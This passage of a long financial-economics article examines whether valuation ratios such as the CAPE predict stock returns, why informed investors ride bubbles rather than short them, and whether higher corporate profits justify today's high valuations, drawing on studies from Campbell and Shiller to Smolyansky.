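The fitted line for the smoothed earnings yield scored well over the whole period, at 7.9%, but the fitted lines' successes all came before 1980. In the last 25 years, every fitted line did worse than the average. The restrictions at best turned a clear failure into a very small gain, and the dividend-price ratio still scored −8.0% with them.

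A low R-squared can still be useful, because returns are so noisy that even a perfect model of expected returns would have one. Campbell and Thompson calculate that an R-squared of 7.9% would let an investor increase average portfolio returns by about two thirds before trading costs, partly by taking more risk. The gain would be far smaller with the more recent R-squared values.

Newer data have not improved the results. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 variables that researchers had proposed since the earlier study, along with the original 17. More than a third of the new variables no longer worked even with hindsight, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample. An earlier version, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction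 II*, lists monthly results up to 2020, in which the dividend-price ratio scored −0.12% and the ordinary earnings yield −1.24%. The slope for the earnings yield fell from 0.97 in the first half of the sample to 0.04 in the second, so the relation had practically disappeared.

Cochrane argues that poor out-of-sample results don't refute the claim that valuations predict returns. In simulations where all variation in the dividend yield reflects changes in expected returns, the out-of-sample results were at least as bad as the real ones 30–40% of the time. A forecaster with a few decades of noisy data estimates the slope so badly that forecasts based on a real relation can be less accurate than the historical average for a long time. Campbell and Thompson's earlier draft, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, reaches the same conclusion. But Cochrane acknowledges that investors can't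 do much with a true relation if it regularly fails in real time.

These tests also concern forecasts for the next month or year, and Campbell and Shiller never claimed that valuations predict much over such short periods. An out-of-sample test of ten-year forecasts would be more relevant to their claim, but only nine complete decades have passed since 1927.

### Three forecasts and what happened

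With so few decades, some individual forecasts are worth checking. At the start of 2000, Campbell and Shiller's ten-year regression on the dividend-price ratio implied a fall of 0.6 in the logarithm of the real share price. They translated this as a 55% loss, but the correct figure is 45%, because *e*^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55 is the fraction of the real price that would remain.

The S&P 500 averaged 1,426 in January 2000 and 1,124 in January 2010, a fall of 21%. Consumer prices rose by 28% over the same period, so the real loss was 39%. Campbell and Shiller adjust for inflation using producer prices, which rose by about 42%. By that measure the loss was 44%, almost exactly what the regression line implied. With dividends included, the regression predicted a real loss of 36%, while shareholders lost about 27% after adjusting for consumer prices.

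The forecast was remarkably accurate, but that was luck, because a regression with an R-squared of 9% normally misses by much more. It also looked far too gloomy for most of the decade. In October 2007, almost eight years in, the real loss was only 13%, and only a banking crisis brought prices down to the forecast level. The regression on the CAPE implied an even larger fall, but Campbell and Shiller did not believe it because a CAPE of 44.9 was so far outside the range of their data.

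Their 1998 edition did worse. Shen's *The P/E Ratio and Stock Market Performance* (2000) quotes its prediction of "substantial declines in real stock prices, and real stock returns close to zero" over ten years. Real prices rose by about 10% from January 1998 to January 2008, but fell by 46% from January 1999 to January 2009. Whether even a ten-year forecast proves right can depend on what happens in its final months.

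Forecasts based on valuations clearly failed in the mid-2010s. In January 2015 the CAPE was about 26.5 and the dividend yield was 1.9%. Someone who expected real earnings to grow by 1.5% a year and the CAPE to fall to 17 over ten years would have forecast a real return of −0.9% a year. Using the inverse of the CAPE as the forecast gave a less pessimistic 3.8%. Investors actually earned nearly 10% a year after inflation.

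| Part of the yearly return, January 2015–January 2025 | Forecast with a falling CAPE | Outcome (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend yield | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Growth in ten-year average real earnings | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Change in the CAPE | −4.3% | +3.4% |
| Total | −0.9% | 9.8% |

Faster earnings growth explains about 3 points of the error. Some of that growth was foreseeable, because in 2015 the ten-year earnings average still included the profit collapse of 2008 and 2009, which was bound to drop out. The other 7.7 points came from the CAPE, which rose to about 37 instead of falling as forecast, and more careful work with the earnings figures would not have corrected that part of the error.

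The CAPE has also been worse at predicting one-year returns in recent decades. In *Does High CAPE Predict Low Market Returns?*, published by Advisor Perspectives, Columbia Business School professor Harry Mamaysky sorted all months since 1881 into nine groups by how far the CAPE was above or below its rising long-run trend. Shares returned an average of 19.7% in the year after months in the cheapest group and 2.4% after months in the most expensive one. Since 2003, though, the average after the most expensive months has been 7.7%. Mamaysky concludes that the CAPE would not have been an effective forecasting tool over the past 20 years. That may be right for one-year forecasts, but 20 years contain only two separate ten-year periods, too few to show that the ten-year relation has ended.

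### The forecast from late 2026

If inflation averages 2.5%, Leger's forecast of 1.3% a year over 16 years means that shareholders would lose a little over 1% a year in purchasing power. The inverse of the CAPE (1 / 40.3) gives a real return of 2.5% a year. The two forecasts differ by almost 4 percentage points a year, even though both methods use the same ratio.

Both numbers have a wide margin of error. Real returns over ten-year periods in the US have had a standard deviation of roughly 5 percentage points a year. A model with an R-squared of 40% still leaves √0.6, or 77%, of that standard deviation, which is 3.9 points, so a 95% range extends nearly 8 points on each side of the forecast. The 2015 forecast from the inverse of the CAPE missed by 6 points, which was within that range, but the forecast with a falling CAPE missed by almost 11, which was well outside it.

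Over 16 years, good and bad luck have more time to cancel out, so the margin shrinks to about 6 points if the model explains the same share of the variation. Leger's central forecast of 1.3% a year then has a range of −4.7% to 7.3%. With all dividends reinvested, $100 would become about $123 on the central forecast, and between $46 and $309 within the range. Even the top of that range is below the roughly 9% a year that US shares have returned since the 1870s.

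The true range is even wider, because this calculation treats the slope of the line as known, although the slope is estimated from about 14 independent decades. It also applies the line at a CAPE that the US market had previously reached only around the dot-com peak.

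## Why do informed investors not push overvalued prices back down?

Milton Friedman in 1953 and Eugene Fama in 1965 gave economists a reason to think that overpricing cannot last. If enthusiasts push a share above what it is worth, professionals will sell it. Those who don't own the share can sell it short by borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later to return to the lender, and they profit if the price has fallen. The professionals' selling drives the price down until there is no profit left to make, and the enthusiasts, who bought high and sold low, run out of money.

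A market can keep rising even when many professionals consider it too expensive. The 1990s boom and Japan's both lasted for years after the first warnings.

### The risks of betting against a bubble

The Nasdaq Composite index stood at 1,114 in August 1996, peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, and was back at 1,114 in October 2002 (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004, *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*). Someone who sold $100 of the index short in August 1996 would have owed shares worth $453 at the peak. After more than six years, the short seller would have broken even, before paying fees to borrow the shares.

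De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, showed that the danger of such interim losses is enough to keep prices wrong. In their model, two assets pay exactly the same certain dividend. Investors can always exchange the first for $1. The second exists in a fixed quantity, so its price depends on demand, and some of that demand comes from "noise traders", who act on worthless information. Informed investors know that the second asset is also worth $1, but they must sell it one period later, at a price that depends on the mood of the next noise traders. The price is:

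*p* = 1 + *μ*(*ρ* − *ρ*\*) / (1 + *r*) + *μρ*\* / *r* − 2*γμ*²*σ*² / [*r*(1 + *r*)²]

In this formula, *μ* is the share of noise traders, *ρ* is the amount by which they currently overestimate next period's price, *ρ*\* is the average of that error and *σ*² its variance, *r* is the dividend, and *γ* measures how much investors dislike risk. If half the traders are noise traders, their average error is 2 cents and the dividend is 5 cents, the third term adds 20 cents to the price. The last term lowers the price because investors want a discount for holding an asset with an unpredictable resale value. Erratic opinions alone therefore make the asset underpriced, so it becomes overpriced only if noise traders are optimistic enough to outweigh this discount.

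Professional investors usually cannot wait indefinitely for noise traders to change their minds, because most of the money they manage belongs to other people. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) modelled clients who judge a fund by its results because they cannot judge its strategy. In their numerical example, an asset is worth $1 but pessimists have pushed it down to $0.90, and the funds have put all their money into it. If the pessimism deepens, the price drops to $0.76. Clients see a loss of 15% and withdraw money, which leaves the funds with 18% less capital. The managers then have to sell almost 4% of their holdings, just as the potential gain has risen from 11% to 31%. If clients had added money instead, the price would have fallen only to $0.80.

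The clients are being reasonable, since they can't tell from the losses alone whether the cause was bad luck or bad judgement. The example concerns an underpriced asset, but a short seller in a boom faces the same pressure, and the potential losses have no upper limit.

Short selling also costs money, and *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) lists the main costs. Short sellers must leave the proceeds in an account that pays little or no interest, and add more money as security. They pay a fee if the shares are hard to borrow, and the lender may demand the shares back at any time. These costs help explain how the online travel agency Priceline.com could reach a market value of $30 billion in April 1999, more than the combined value of all the major US airlines.

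Investors face fewer costs when they buy underpriced shares than when they short overpriced ones, so limits to arbitrage should preserve overpricing more than underpricing. In *The limits of the limits of arbitrage*, Brav, Heaton and Li (2010) compared steadier shares with shares whose prices swing a lot independently of the market, which makes them risky to bet on. They found strong evidence that limits to arbitrage explain overpricing, but none that they explain underpricing.

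The cost of borrowing shares matters much less when betting against a whole market, because investors can sell index futures instead. Informed investors who already own shares can get out by selling them, without a short sale. High costs and nervous clients explain why few people bet against a bubble, but not why anyone who recognises one would stay invested.

### Why it can pay to stay

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a market without most of these obstacles. The informed traders in the model don't mind risk, have no clients, and together have enough money to end the bubble, but it still lasts for a while.

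At first, the share price grows at a rate *g*, which is above the safe interest rate *r*, and good business news justifies this growth. At a random moment, the news stops being good enough to justify it, and the shares' true value then grows only at *r*. The price keeps growing at *g* because enthusiasts who believe in a new era buy the shares that informed traders sell, up to a limit.

The informed traders notice the overpricing one after another, and none of them can tell whether they are among the first or the last to notice. Once enough of them have sold, the enthusiasts cannot absorb any more shares and the price drops to the true value. If that never happens, the bubble bursts by itself when it reaches a maximum size. Traders who sell just before the crash do best. Those who sell much earlier miss a lot of growth, and those still holding shares when the crash comes lose everything the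 bubble had added.

When should a trader sell? Suppose the hazard rate of a crash is *h* and a crash would destroy a share *β* of the price. Selling now instead of a short time Δ later avoids an expected loss of *h* × Δ × *β* per dollar invested. It also gives up extra growth of (*g* − *r*) × Δ. The trader should therefore stay in as long as:

***h* < (*g* − *r*) / *β***

If prices grow 10 percentage points a year faster than safe savings and a crash would cut them by 40%, the highest crash rate worth accepting is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25% a year. This continuous rate corresponds to a 22% chance of a crash within twelve months, and it applies only if the trader can sell at any moment. For someone who decides only once a year and gets no extra growth in a crash year, the limit is a 20% chance. Investors who dislike risk should sell when the chance is lower.

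The limit falls as the bubble grows, because there is more to lose. With 10 points of extra growth and no other change in the shares' value, it develops as follows:

| Years since the price left its true value | Share of the price lost in a crash | Stay while the yearly hazard rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 55% |
| 5 | 39% | 25% |
| 10 | 63% | 16% |
| 15 | 78% | 13% |

So a trader who is certain that shares are overpriced, and thinks a crash this year is quite possible, can still be right to hold them.

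### How long the bubble lasts

Economists used to rule out such bubbles by reasoning backwards. If everyone knew that prices would collapse on Friday, they would all sell on Thursday. Prices would then collapse on Thursday, so everyone would sell on Wednesday, and so on back to the present.

In the model this chain breaks because traders do not know what the others know. Suppose it takes three years for enough traders to notice the overvaluation that they could burst the bubble by selling together. None of them can yet be sure that enough others have noticed. Being sure of that takes another three years, and being sure that enough others are sure takes three more. Fear of a crash makes everyone sell somewhat earlier. But an earlier crash is also smaller, so staying invested is less frightening, and traders do not bring their selling dates all the way forward to the present.

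In the version where the informed traders burst the bubble themselves, the share of the price lost in the crash is:

*β*\* = (*g* − *r*) × (1 − *e*^(−*λw*)) / *λ*

Here *w* is the time until enough traders have noticed the bubble, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which justified growth turns into a bubble. With 20 percentage points of extra growth a year, *λ* = 5% and *w* = 3 years, the crash comes 4.1 years after the bubble begins and cuts the price by 56%. Each trader stays invested for about 13 months after noticing the bubble. If they all sold as soon as they noticed, the crash would come after three years and cut the price by 45%.

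With 10 points of extra growth, traders stay in for only three months after noticing the bubble. In these examples, the bubble lasts mostly because awareness spreads slowly, and deliberate riding adds less than one might expect. The results are sensitive to the assumed values, though. With 20 points of extra growth and *w* = 6 years, informed traders never burst the bubble, and it continues until it collapses by itself.

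Abreu and Brunnermeier assume the enthusiasts' behaviour and the path of the price instead of deriving them. They also assume that traders cannot detect each other's selling before the crash, although real traders can learn something from prices and trading volumes. The model shows that rational investors can let a bubble persist, but it can't predict how long a particular one will last.

### Why minor news can trigger the fall

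If a bubble lasts because traders don't know when others will sell, anything that makes them sell at the same time can end it. Abreu and Brunnermeier add surprise events to their model that contain no information about the shares' value. Traders who have known about the overpricing for some time take such an event as a signal to sell. If there are enough of them, the price collapses, even though the event looks far too small to have caused it. A date that everybody knows in advance makes no difference in the model, because traders have already allowed for it.

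The sale can also fail to burst the bubble. If too few traders have noticed the overpricing, the price holds, and those who sold learn that the bubble began more recently than they feared. They buy back in, and for a while the bubble is less likely to burst than before. The same can happen after a sudden drop in prices, which may lead to either a crash or a rebound.

The brief drop in share prices after Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech of December 1996 resembles a failed attack of this kind, but investors may simply have decided that Greenspan was wrong. If the model is roughly right, looking for news big enough to justify a crash is a poor way to predict one. The number of investors already waiting for an excuse to sell, which nobody publishes, matters more than the size of the news.

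### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions. They are free to sell short, so they are the investors one would most expect to have bet against the technology bubble of the late 1990s. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) studied what these funds did, using the quarterly lists of shareholdings that large investors must file with the US securities regulator. Their sample covers 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000, chosen from sources published before 1998 so that later success could not influence the selection. They defined "technology shares" as the 20% of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales.

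| End of | Technology shares in hedge funds' shareholdings | In the whole US market |
|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 | 31% | 21% |

In June 1999, the managers had held only 16% in technology shares. They bought more before these shares nearly doubled between September 1999 and February 2000. Their exposure relative to the market peaked in September 1999, half a year before prices did, but they were still heavily overweight when prices peaked.

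Brunnermeier and Nagel then calculated the returns of an imaginary fund that copied the managers' technology holdings at the end of each quarter. The fund beat similar Nasdaq shares by about 4.5% on average over the next quarter. The managers had no such success with other shares. On average, they owned 0.54% of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, so they had begun to sell in time.

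These results suggest that the managers knew their shares were overvalued, but the evidence is limited. Twelve quarters is a short record, and the 4.5% falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The figure also compares their picks with other technology shares, which crashed too. A manager could therefore do well on this measure by selling one internet company before its collapse and buying another that was still rising, without foreseeing the end of the boom.

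Lists of shareholdings also leave out short positions and derivatives. A fund that owns $100 million of technology shares and has shorted $150 million of other technology shares is betting against the sector, but its filing shows only the shares it owns, so it appears to be betting on the sector. The lists are quarterly, so they also miss trades that a manager opens and closes within the quarter.

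To fill the first gap, Brunnermeier and Nagel examined how the funds' monthly returns moved with technology shares. An index of funds run by the five largest managers behaved as if 49% of its net shareholdings were in technology. Many funds sold short, but mostly to protect themselves against a fall in the overall market. Even specialist short sellers, who managed only about 0.3% of hedge fund money, did not target technology until after July 1999. The method gives averages for groups of funds and can't identify individual trades, but these results make a large hidden bet against the bubble unlikely.

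Julian Robertson's Tiger Management refused to join the boom and sold virtually all its technology shares in 1999. Its returns fell behind and clients left, even after it doubled the notice period for withdrawals to six months. In the last quarter of 1999, clients withdrew about 25% of the assets in Tiger's Jaguar Fund. Robertson announced in March 2000 that the fund would close, just as technology prices began to tumble. Shleifer and Vishny had described a very similar process three years earlier.

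Soros Fund Management bet on a collapse too early, in the first half of 1999. During the third quarter it raised technology stocks from less than 20% to about 60% of its holdings, and new money flowed in. It was still heavily invested when prices fell, and Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran its Quantum Fund, resigned in April 2000. He said, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Unlike Tiger, Soros's firm survived the bubble.

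The 53 managers owned only about 0.3% of all US shares, so they could hardly have stopped the boom by themselves. In Stanford GSB's *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks* (2005), Nagel said the many unsophisticated investors whose behaviour the funds could predict were more likely to blame.

### The South Sea bubble

Investors were riding bubbles long before hedge funds existed. In 1720, shares in Britain's South Sea Company, which offered to exchange its stock for government debt, soared and then collapsed. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) examines the daily trades of Hoare's Bank, a young London bank, and concludes that the bank knew the shares were in a bubble, bought them anyway and made a profit. Restrictions on short selling did not hold it back, and it did not have the conflicts that come with managing other people's money. Its behaviour fits Abreu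 and Brunnermeier's explanation better than the older ones. However, it is only one bank, and one that did well enough to leave good records.

Other investors with an opinion on the bubble had mixed results. Thomas Guy, the founder of Guy's Hospital in London, sold South Sea stock at an average of £420, about half its later peak, according to Financial History (2018). He also lost money by selling options that gave others the right to buy the stock at a fixed price. The options would have been very profitable for him if they had expired a month later. Isaac Newton sold at a profit of £3,500, bought back in, and lost £20,000.

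### Bubbles in the laboratory

Economists can always argue about what a share in a real market was worth. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams removed that doubt in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988). Participants traded an asset for real money, usually over 15 periods. It paid a random dividend after each period, and everyone knew the odds. If the average dividend is 24 cents, the asset is worth $3.60 at the start, 24 cents less after each payment, and nothing at the end. Even so, 14 of the 22 markets had a bubble and a crash. Bubbles were less common when the traders had experience, but still occurred.

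Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that these traders were knowingly riding the bubble. Lei, Noussair and Plott (2001) banned reselling, so nobody could buy the asset hoping to sell it at a higher price, but some participants still paid too much. Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl (2012) found much less mispricing when they described the asset as shares in a gold mine that was running out, which suggests that many people had not understood why its value should fall.

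Informed traders had some power in these small markets. Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2005) mixed experienced traders with beginners and found that bubbles shrank considerably even when only two of the six traders were experienced. Haruvy and Noussair (2006) allowed short selling, which lowered prices, sometimes below what the asset was worth. Both results favour Friedman and Fama's argument. But two traders out of six make up a far larger share of their market than the hedge funds did in 1999, and laboratory traders know exactly when the game ends.

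### Perhaps the prices were not too high

Informed investors would also have no reason to push prices down if shares were not overvalued. Pastor and Veronesi argue that technology share prices in March 2000 may have been rational, because uncertainty about a company's growth makes its shares more valuable.

In the simplest valuation formula, the price of a share is its next dividend divided by (*r* − *g*), where *r* is now the return investors require and *g* is the growth rate of dividends. If *r* is 10% and *g* is 5%, the share is worth 20 times its dividend. If *g* is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth 12.5 or 50 times its dividend, an average of 31.25. The average is higher than 20, even though expected growth is still 5%, because faster growth adds much more value than slower growth takes away.

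Pastor and Veronesi apply this to a share that costs 50 times its dividend when investors require a return of 20% a year. If dividend growth is certain, it has to be 18% a year forever to justify the price. If growth could be anything within a range, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough. The price then looks far less absurd, but that price depends on extreme outcomes. By the same formula, about two thirds of the share's value comes from the best tenth of the range, in which dividends grow by more than 18.6% a year forever.

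Their full model avoids this problem by assuming that competition eventually ends a company's unusual profits. They calculated how much uncertainty would justify Nasdaq's peak prices and found it high but plausible, because it implied price swings about as large as the real ones. They claim only that the prices do not prove investors were irrational, not that investors were fully rational.

However, large price swings are weak evidence for this view, because fickle noise traders cause them too. A better test is whether informed investors could profit at the expense of others. If prices were rational, hedge funds should not have beaten similar technology shares. They did so by 4.5% a quarter, which is some evidence against Pastor and Veronesi, although the data cover only twelve quarters.

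Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applied their argument to AI-related shares and concluded that the shares' valuation ratios will fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer. The column added that the models cannot predict when the boom will end, or whether it will end badly.

Uncertain growth explains high prices for single companies much better than for a whole market, because one company can become many times larger, but the profits of all companies together cannot outgrow the economy forever. Suppose investors require a 6% return and expect the market's dividends to grow by 1.5% a year. Replacing that forecast with equal chances of 0.5% and 2.5% growth raises the market's value by only 5%. If investors require a 4% return, the same uncertainty adds 19%, still far less than the increase from the lower required return itself.

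## Have globalisation and higher profits raised the normal level?

US corporate profits have grown faster than the economy since the early 1980s, although they cannot do so forever. *The record gap between corporate profits and worker pay* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, showing that profits rose from 8% of GDP in 1982 to 15.85%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the trend because 1982 was a recession year, but companies still earn a much larger share of the country's output than they did then, so a baseline taken from the past century may be too low for today's market.

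How much too low depends on the ratio. Market value to GDP is the product of two other ratios:

**market value / GDP = (profits / GDP) × (market value / profits)**

If the profit share doubles and investors pay the same price for each dollar of profit, market value to GDP doubles and stays there. The ordinary price-earnings ratio doesn't change, because price and profits have both doubled. The CAPE rises temporarily.

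### Sales abroad

When a US company builds cars in Germany and sells them there, the profits raise its share price, but the cars count towards German GDP. Growing foreign business therefore raises the US ratio of market value to GDP without making shares more expensive relative to earnings. The price-earnings ratio doesn't have this problem, because earnings include foreign profits.

Goldman Sachs estimates that S&P 500 companies earned 28% of their 2024 revenue abroad, according to AllMind's *Goldman analyzes foreign sales exposure of U.S. firms*. The share was 56% for information technology and 67% for chip companies. About a quarter of S&P 500 companies report no foreign revenue. Investing.com's article of the same title quotes the bank's warning that companies have some freedom in how they assign sales to regions. S&P Global puts the foreign share at 35.9% for the first quarter of 2025,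 but counts only companies that report foreign business.

Goldman considers it a reasonable approximation to treat foreign sales as being as profitable as domestic ones. On that basis, if the market is worth 200% of GDP, the 28% of sales made abroad account for 56 percentage points and domestic sales for 144. Even if US companies had once sold nothing abroad, the rise to 28% would have increased the ratio of market value to GDP by only 39% (1 / 0.72 = 1.39). They were already selling abroad decades ago, so the true effect must be smaller.

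Historical data also suggest that foreign sales were not the main cause. Kuvshinov and Zimmermann (2020), in *The Big Bang*, collected stock market data for 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016. They found no systematic increase in listed companies' sales relative to their home country's output between 1990 and 2016. Company accounts normally include foreign sales, so a large expansion abroad should have raised this ratio, unless the same companies' domestic sales fell relative to output. Profit per unit of sales, however, rose strongly across these countries.

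Globalisation may have helped raise profits. A company that moves production to a country with lower wages can keep part of the savings as profit, at least until its competitors do the same. A company can also shift profits to a low-tax country, for example by having a subsidiary there own its patents and charge the rest of the company to use them. Other explanations have less to do with trade. Governments have cut corporate taxes, companies with few competitors can charge more, and in many countries workers receive a smaller share of what companies produce.

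### One permanent rise in profits

A lasting rise in profits has the same effect on the valuation ratios whatever its cause. Suppose an index has earned 100 a year after inflation for ten years and stands at 1,600, so its CAPE and its ordinary price-earnings ratio are both 16. Market value equals GDP. Profits then rise permanently to 130 a year, and nothing else grows. Investors still pay 16 times current earnings, so the index rises to 2,080.

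| Years since the rise | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average earnings | 100 | 103 | 115 | 124 | 130 |
| CAPE | 20.8 | 20.2 | 18.1 | 16.8 | 16.0 |
| Price to current yearly earnings | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Market value to GDP | 130% | 130% | 130% | 130% | 130% |

A forecaster with a CAPE baseline of 16 would at first wrongly think the index was 30% too expensive. After ten years the CAPE would be back at its baseline, but the ratio of market value to GDP would still look 30% too high, and it would return to its old average only if profits did.

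Higher profits can therefore justify a high ratio of market value to GDP, but they do little to justify a high CAPE. If profitability had jumped once in the 1990s, the effect on the CAPE would have worn off by about 2010. Profits can explain the CAPE of 2026 only if they have kept rising or investors expect them to.

Steady earnings growth raises the CAPE because the ten-year average lags behind current earnings, but the effect is small. If the ordinary price-earnings ratio is 16 and real earnings grow by 1.5% a year, the CAPE is 17.1. If they grow by 4.5% a year, the pace at which average earnings rose in the decade to January 2025, the CAPE is 19.3. This is 13% higher, whereas the CAPE in September 2026 was 132% above its long-run mean.

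Expected growth can have a much larger effect. If investors who require a 6% return raise their forecast of yearly dividend growth from 1.5% to 3%, they will pay 50% more for the same dividend. But if the economy grows by 2% a year, profits that grow by 3% would have to double their share of GDP about every 70 years. Investors may believe this will happen, which would explain the higher price, but they would be mistaken.

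### How much of the boom came from higher profits?

From 1870 until the 1980s, the shares listed in a typical advanced economy were worth about a third of its yearly output. The median ratio of share value to output rose from 20% in 1980 to 100% in 2000, and after two crashes it was still around three times its old norm. According to Kuvshinov and Zimmermann, the ratio rose in all 17 countries they studied, and in every country except Belgium this was the largest structural break (a lasting change in the process behind a series) in 146 years of data.

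To find the cause, they used a standard valuation formula in which the ratio of market value to GDP depends on listed companies' dividends as a share of GDP, the expected growth of those dividends, and the discount rate. They then calculated how far the ratio would have risen if only one of these had changed. Dividends stayed around 1.3% of GDP for more than a century and then roughly tripled, and that increase alone explains 75% of the rise in the ratio. The lower discount rate alone explains about 10%. Because the two effects multiply, together they explain the whole rise. Expected growth is an unlikely cause, because fast dividend growth has not followed high ratios of market value to GDP.

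Michael Smolyansky, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, used simpler arithmetic. Smolyansky (2023), in *End of an era*, starts from an identity that holds for any company:

**net income = EBIT × (1 − interest / EBIT) × (1 − tax rate)**

In 1989, the non-financial companies in the S&P 500 paid 54% of their operating profit, or earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), in interest and taxes. By 2019 they paid 27%. Shareholders therefore kept $73 of every $100 of operating profit instead of $46, an increase of 59% that required no growth in operating profit itself.

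This gain came from a fall in the average interest rate on these companies' debt, from about 10% to 3.7%, and in their effective tax rate, from 34% to 15%. Together, these changes account for 42% of the growth in real net income over the thirty years. Net income grew by 3.8% a year, compared with 2.0% between 1962 and 1989, even though EBIT growth slowed slightly, from 2.4% to 2.2%.

The 54% of 1989 was close to the average since 1962, so 1989 was a fairly typical starting point. But shareholders had kept slightly more in 1962, roughly $52 of every $100 by Smolyansky's formula, compared with $46 in 1989. Without the rise in interest costs between those years, net income would have grown by about 3% a year instead of 2%. A small part of the gain after 1989 therefore restored what shareholders had lost since 1962.

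Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025), in *How the Wealth Was Won*, instead estimated a model of the US economy in which stock values depend on output, how companies divide it between shareholders and others, interest rates, and the reward investors want for bearing risk. They conclude that 40% of the rise in the value of US corporate equity between 1989 and 2017 came from shareholders receiving a larger share of output, mainly at the expense of workers.

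The three sets of results are easier to compare if similar causes are grouped together:

| | Greenwald and colleagues | Smolyansky | Kuvshinov and Zimmermann |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the study explains | Value of US corporate equity per person, 1989–2017 | Price of S&P 500 non-financial shares, 1989–2019 | Market value to GDP in 17 countries since the 1980s |
| Larger share of income for shareholders | 40% | 34% | 75% |
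| Growth of the economy or of sales | 25% | 33% | excluded, since GDP is in the ratio |
| Higher price for the same profits | 35% | 33% | about 10% |

Of Smolyansky's 34%, 28 percentage points come from lower interest and taxes and 6 from higher operating margins. If growth is left out of the two American studies to match the third, shareholders' larger share explains a little over half of the remaining increase in each.

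These percentages are not very precise. An earlier version of the first study, Lettau, Ludvigson and Greenwald's *How the Wealth Was Won*, covered non-financial companies over the same years and attributed 54% of the increase to shareholders' larger share.

### Who lost what shareholders gained

The two American studies roughly agree on how much shareholders gained, but they disagree completely about who lost out. Greenwald and colleagues attribute the gain to lower pay for workers. Smolyansky points out that they find interest and taxes together played no part in the rise of earnings relative to output. In Smolyansky's own figures, lenders and tax authorities lost out, and the margin before interest and taxes, which lower wages should widen, contributed only 9% of profit growth.

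How much further profits can rise depends on whether they rose because companies paid less interest and tax or because labour's share of income shrank. Companies can't pay much less than 3.7% on their debt for long, and a 15% tax rate can fall by at most another 15 points. The gains from lower interest and taxes can therefore hardly be repeated, but labour's share could keep shrinking for decades.

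Smolyansky attributes the disagreement to data and methods. Greenwald and colleagues include private companies and use a model with many assumptions, whereas the identity needs none. But the identity captures only direct effects, so it can't show whether cheaper credit or lower taxes also raised EBIT.

Offshoring might explain part of the gap. Suppose a company has sales of 100, pays 60 in wages and 30 to suppliers, and keeps 10. If it replaces half its workforce with a foreign supplier that charges exactly what those workers cost, profit is still 10% of sales. But the company's own output (wages plus profit) drops from 70 to 40, and labour's share of it from 86% to 75%. A study that treats profits as output multiplied by shareholders' share of output will find a larger share and less output, although shareholders have gained nothing.

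The international data mostly support Smolyansky. Kuvshinov and Zimmermann found that capital income, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, stayed a roughly constant share of GDP in the six countries with suitable data, after subtracting depreciation and housing rents. Listed companies' earnings rose from 10% of this capital income in 1990 to 25% in 2015, so a good part of their gain came from other recipients of capital income. Lower interest and tax payments were a key reason. Sweden and the Netherlands had record stock market booms while capital's share was falling. In the United States, however, capital's share rose, so lower pay may have contributed more there than elsewhere.

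International causes also can't fully explain the American market. *The End of Privilege* (Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri, 2023) describes the sharp rise in share prices since 2007 as specific to the United States.

### Cash instead of earnings

In *A Macroeconomic Perspective on Stock Market Valuation Ratios*, Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2026) make the strongest case that profits can justify a permanently higher price-earnings ratio, and therefore a higher CAPE. They argue that investors care about free cash flow, the cash left for a company's owners and lenders after it has paid its costs and its investments. Free cash flow has risen by about 8 percentage points of corporate output since the early 1980s, while labour's share has fallen by about the same amount, according to Horwich (2026) in *From price-to-earnings to “free cash flow”*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

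CXO Advisory's *Permanently Lower Stock Market Earnings Yield?* summarizes the finding that corporate earnings fell from 9.5% to 4.6% of enterprise value (what companies are worth to shareholders and lenders together) between 1952 and 2025, while free cash flow stayed near 3.6%. A company worth $100 used to earn about $9.50 and reinvest $5.90, leaving $3.60 in free cash flow. Now it earns about $4.60 and reinvests $1.00, leaving the same $3.60. Investors pay about twice as much for each dollar of earnings, but they also get about twice as much of that dollar in cash.

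Unlike the jump from 100 to 130, which stops raising the CAPE after ten years, this change raises the price of a dollar of earnings, so the CAPE stays high for as long as companies need to reinvest so little. Atkeson and colleagues therefore don't expect the traditional ratios to return to their historical averages.

The obvious objection is that shareholders in 1952 benefited from the $5.90, because it paid for new factories and equipment that produced later profits. A company that reinvests only $1.00 would normally grow more slowly, so its shares should be worth less for the same cash flow. The argument works only if companies can now grow as fast as before with much less investment. They may be investing in software, data and expertise, which the official figures capture poorly. Measured capital fell from 144% of enterprise value in 1980 to 44% in 2022. But Horwich notes that the economists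 have left investigating the causes in detail for later work.

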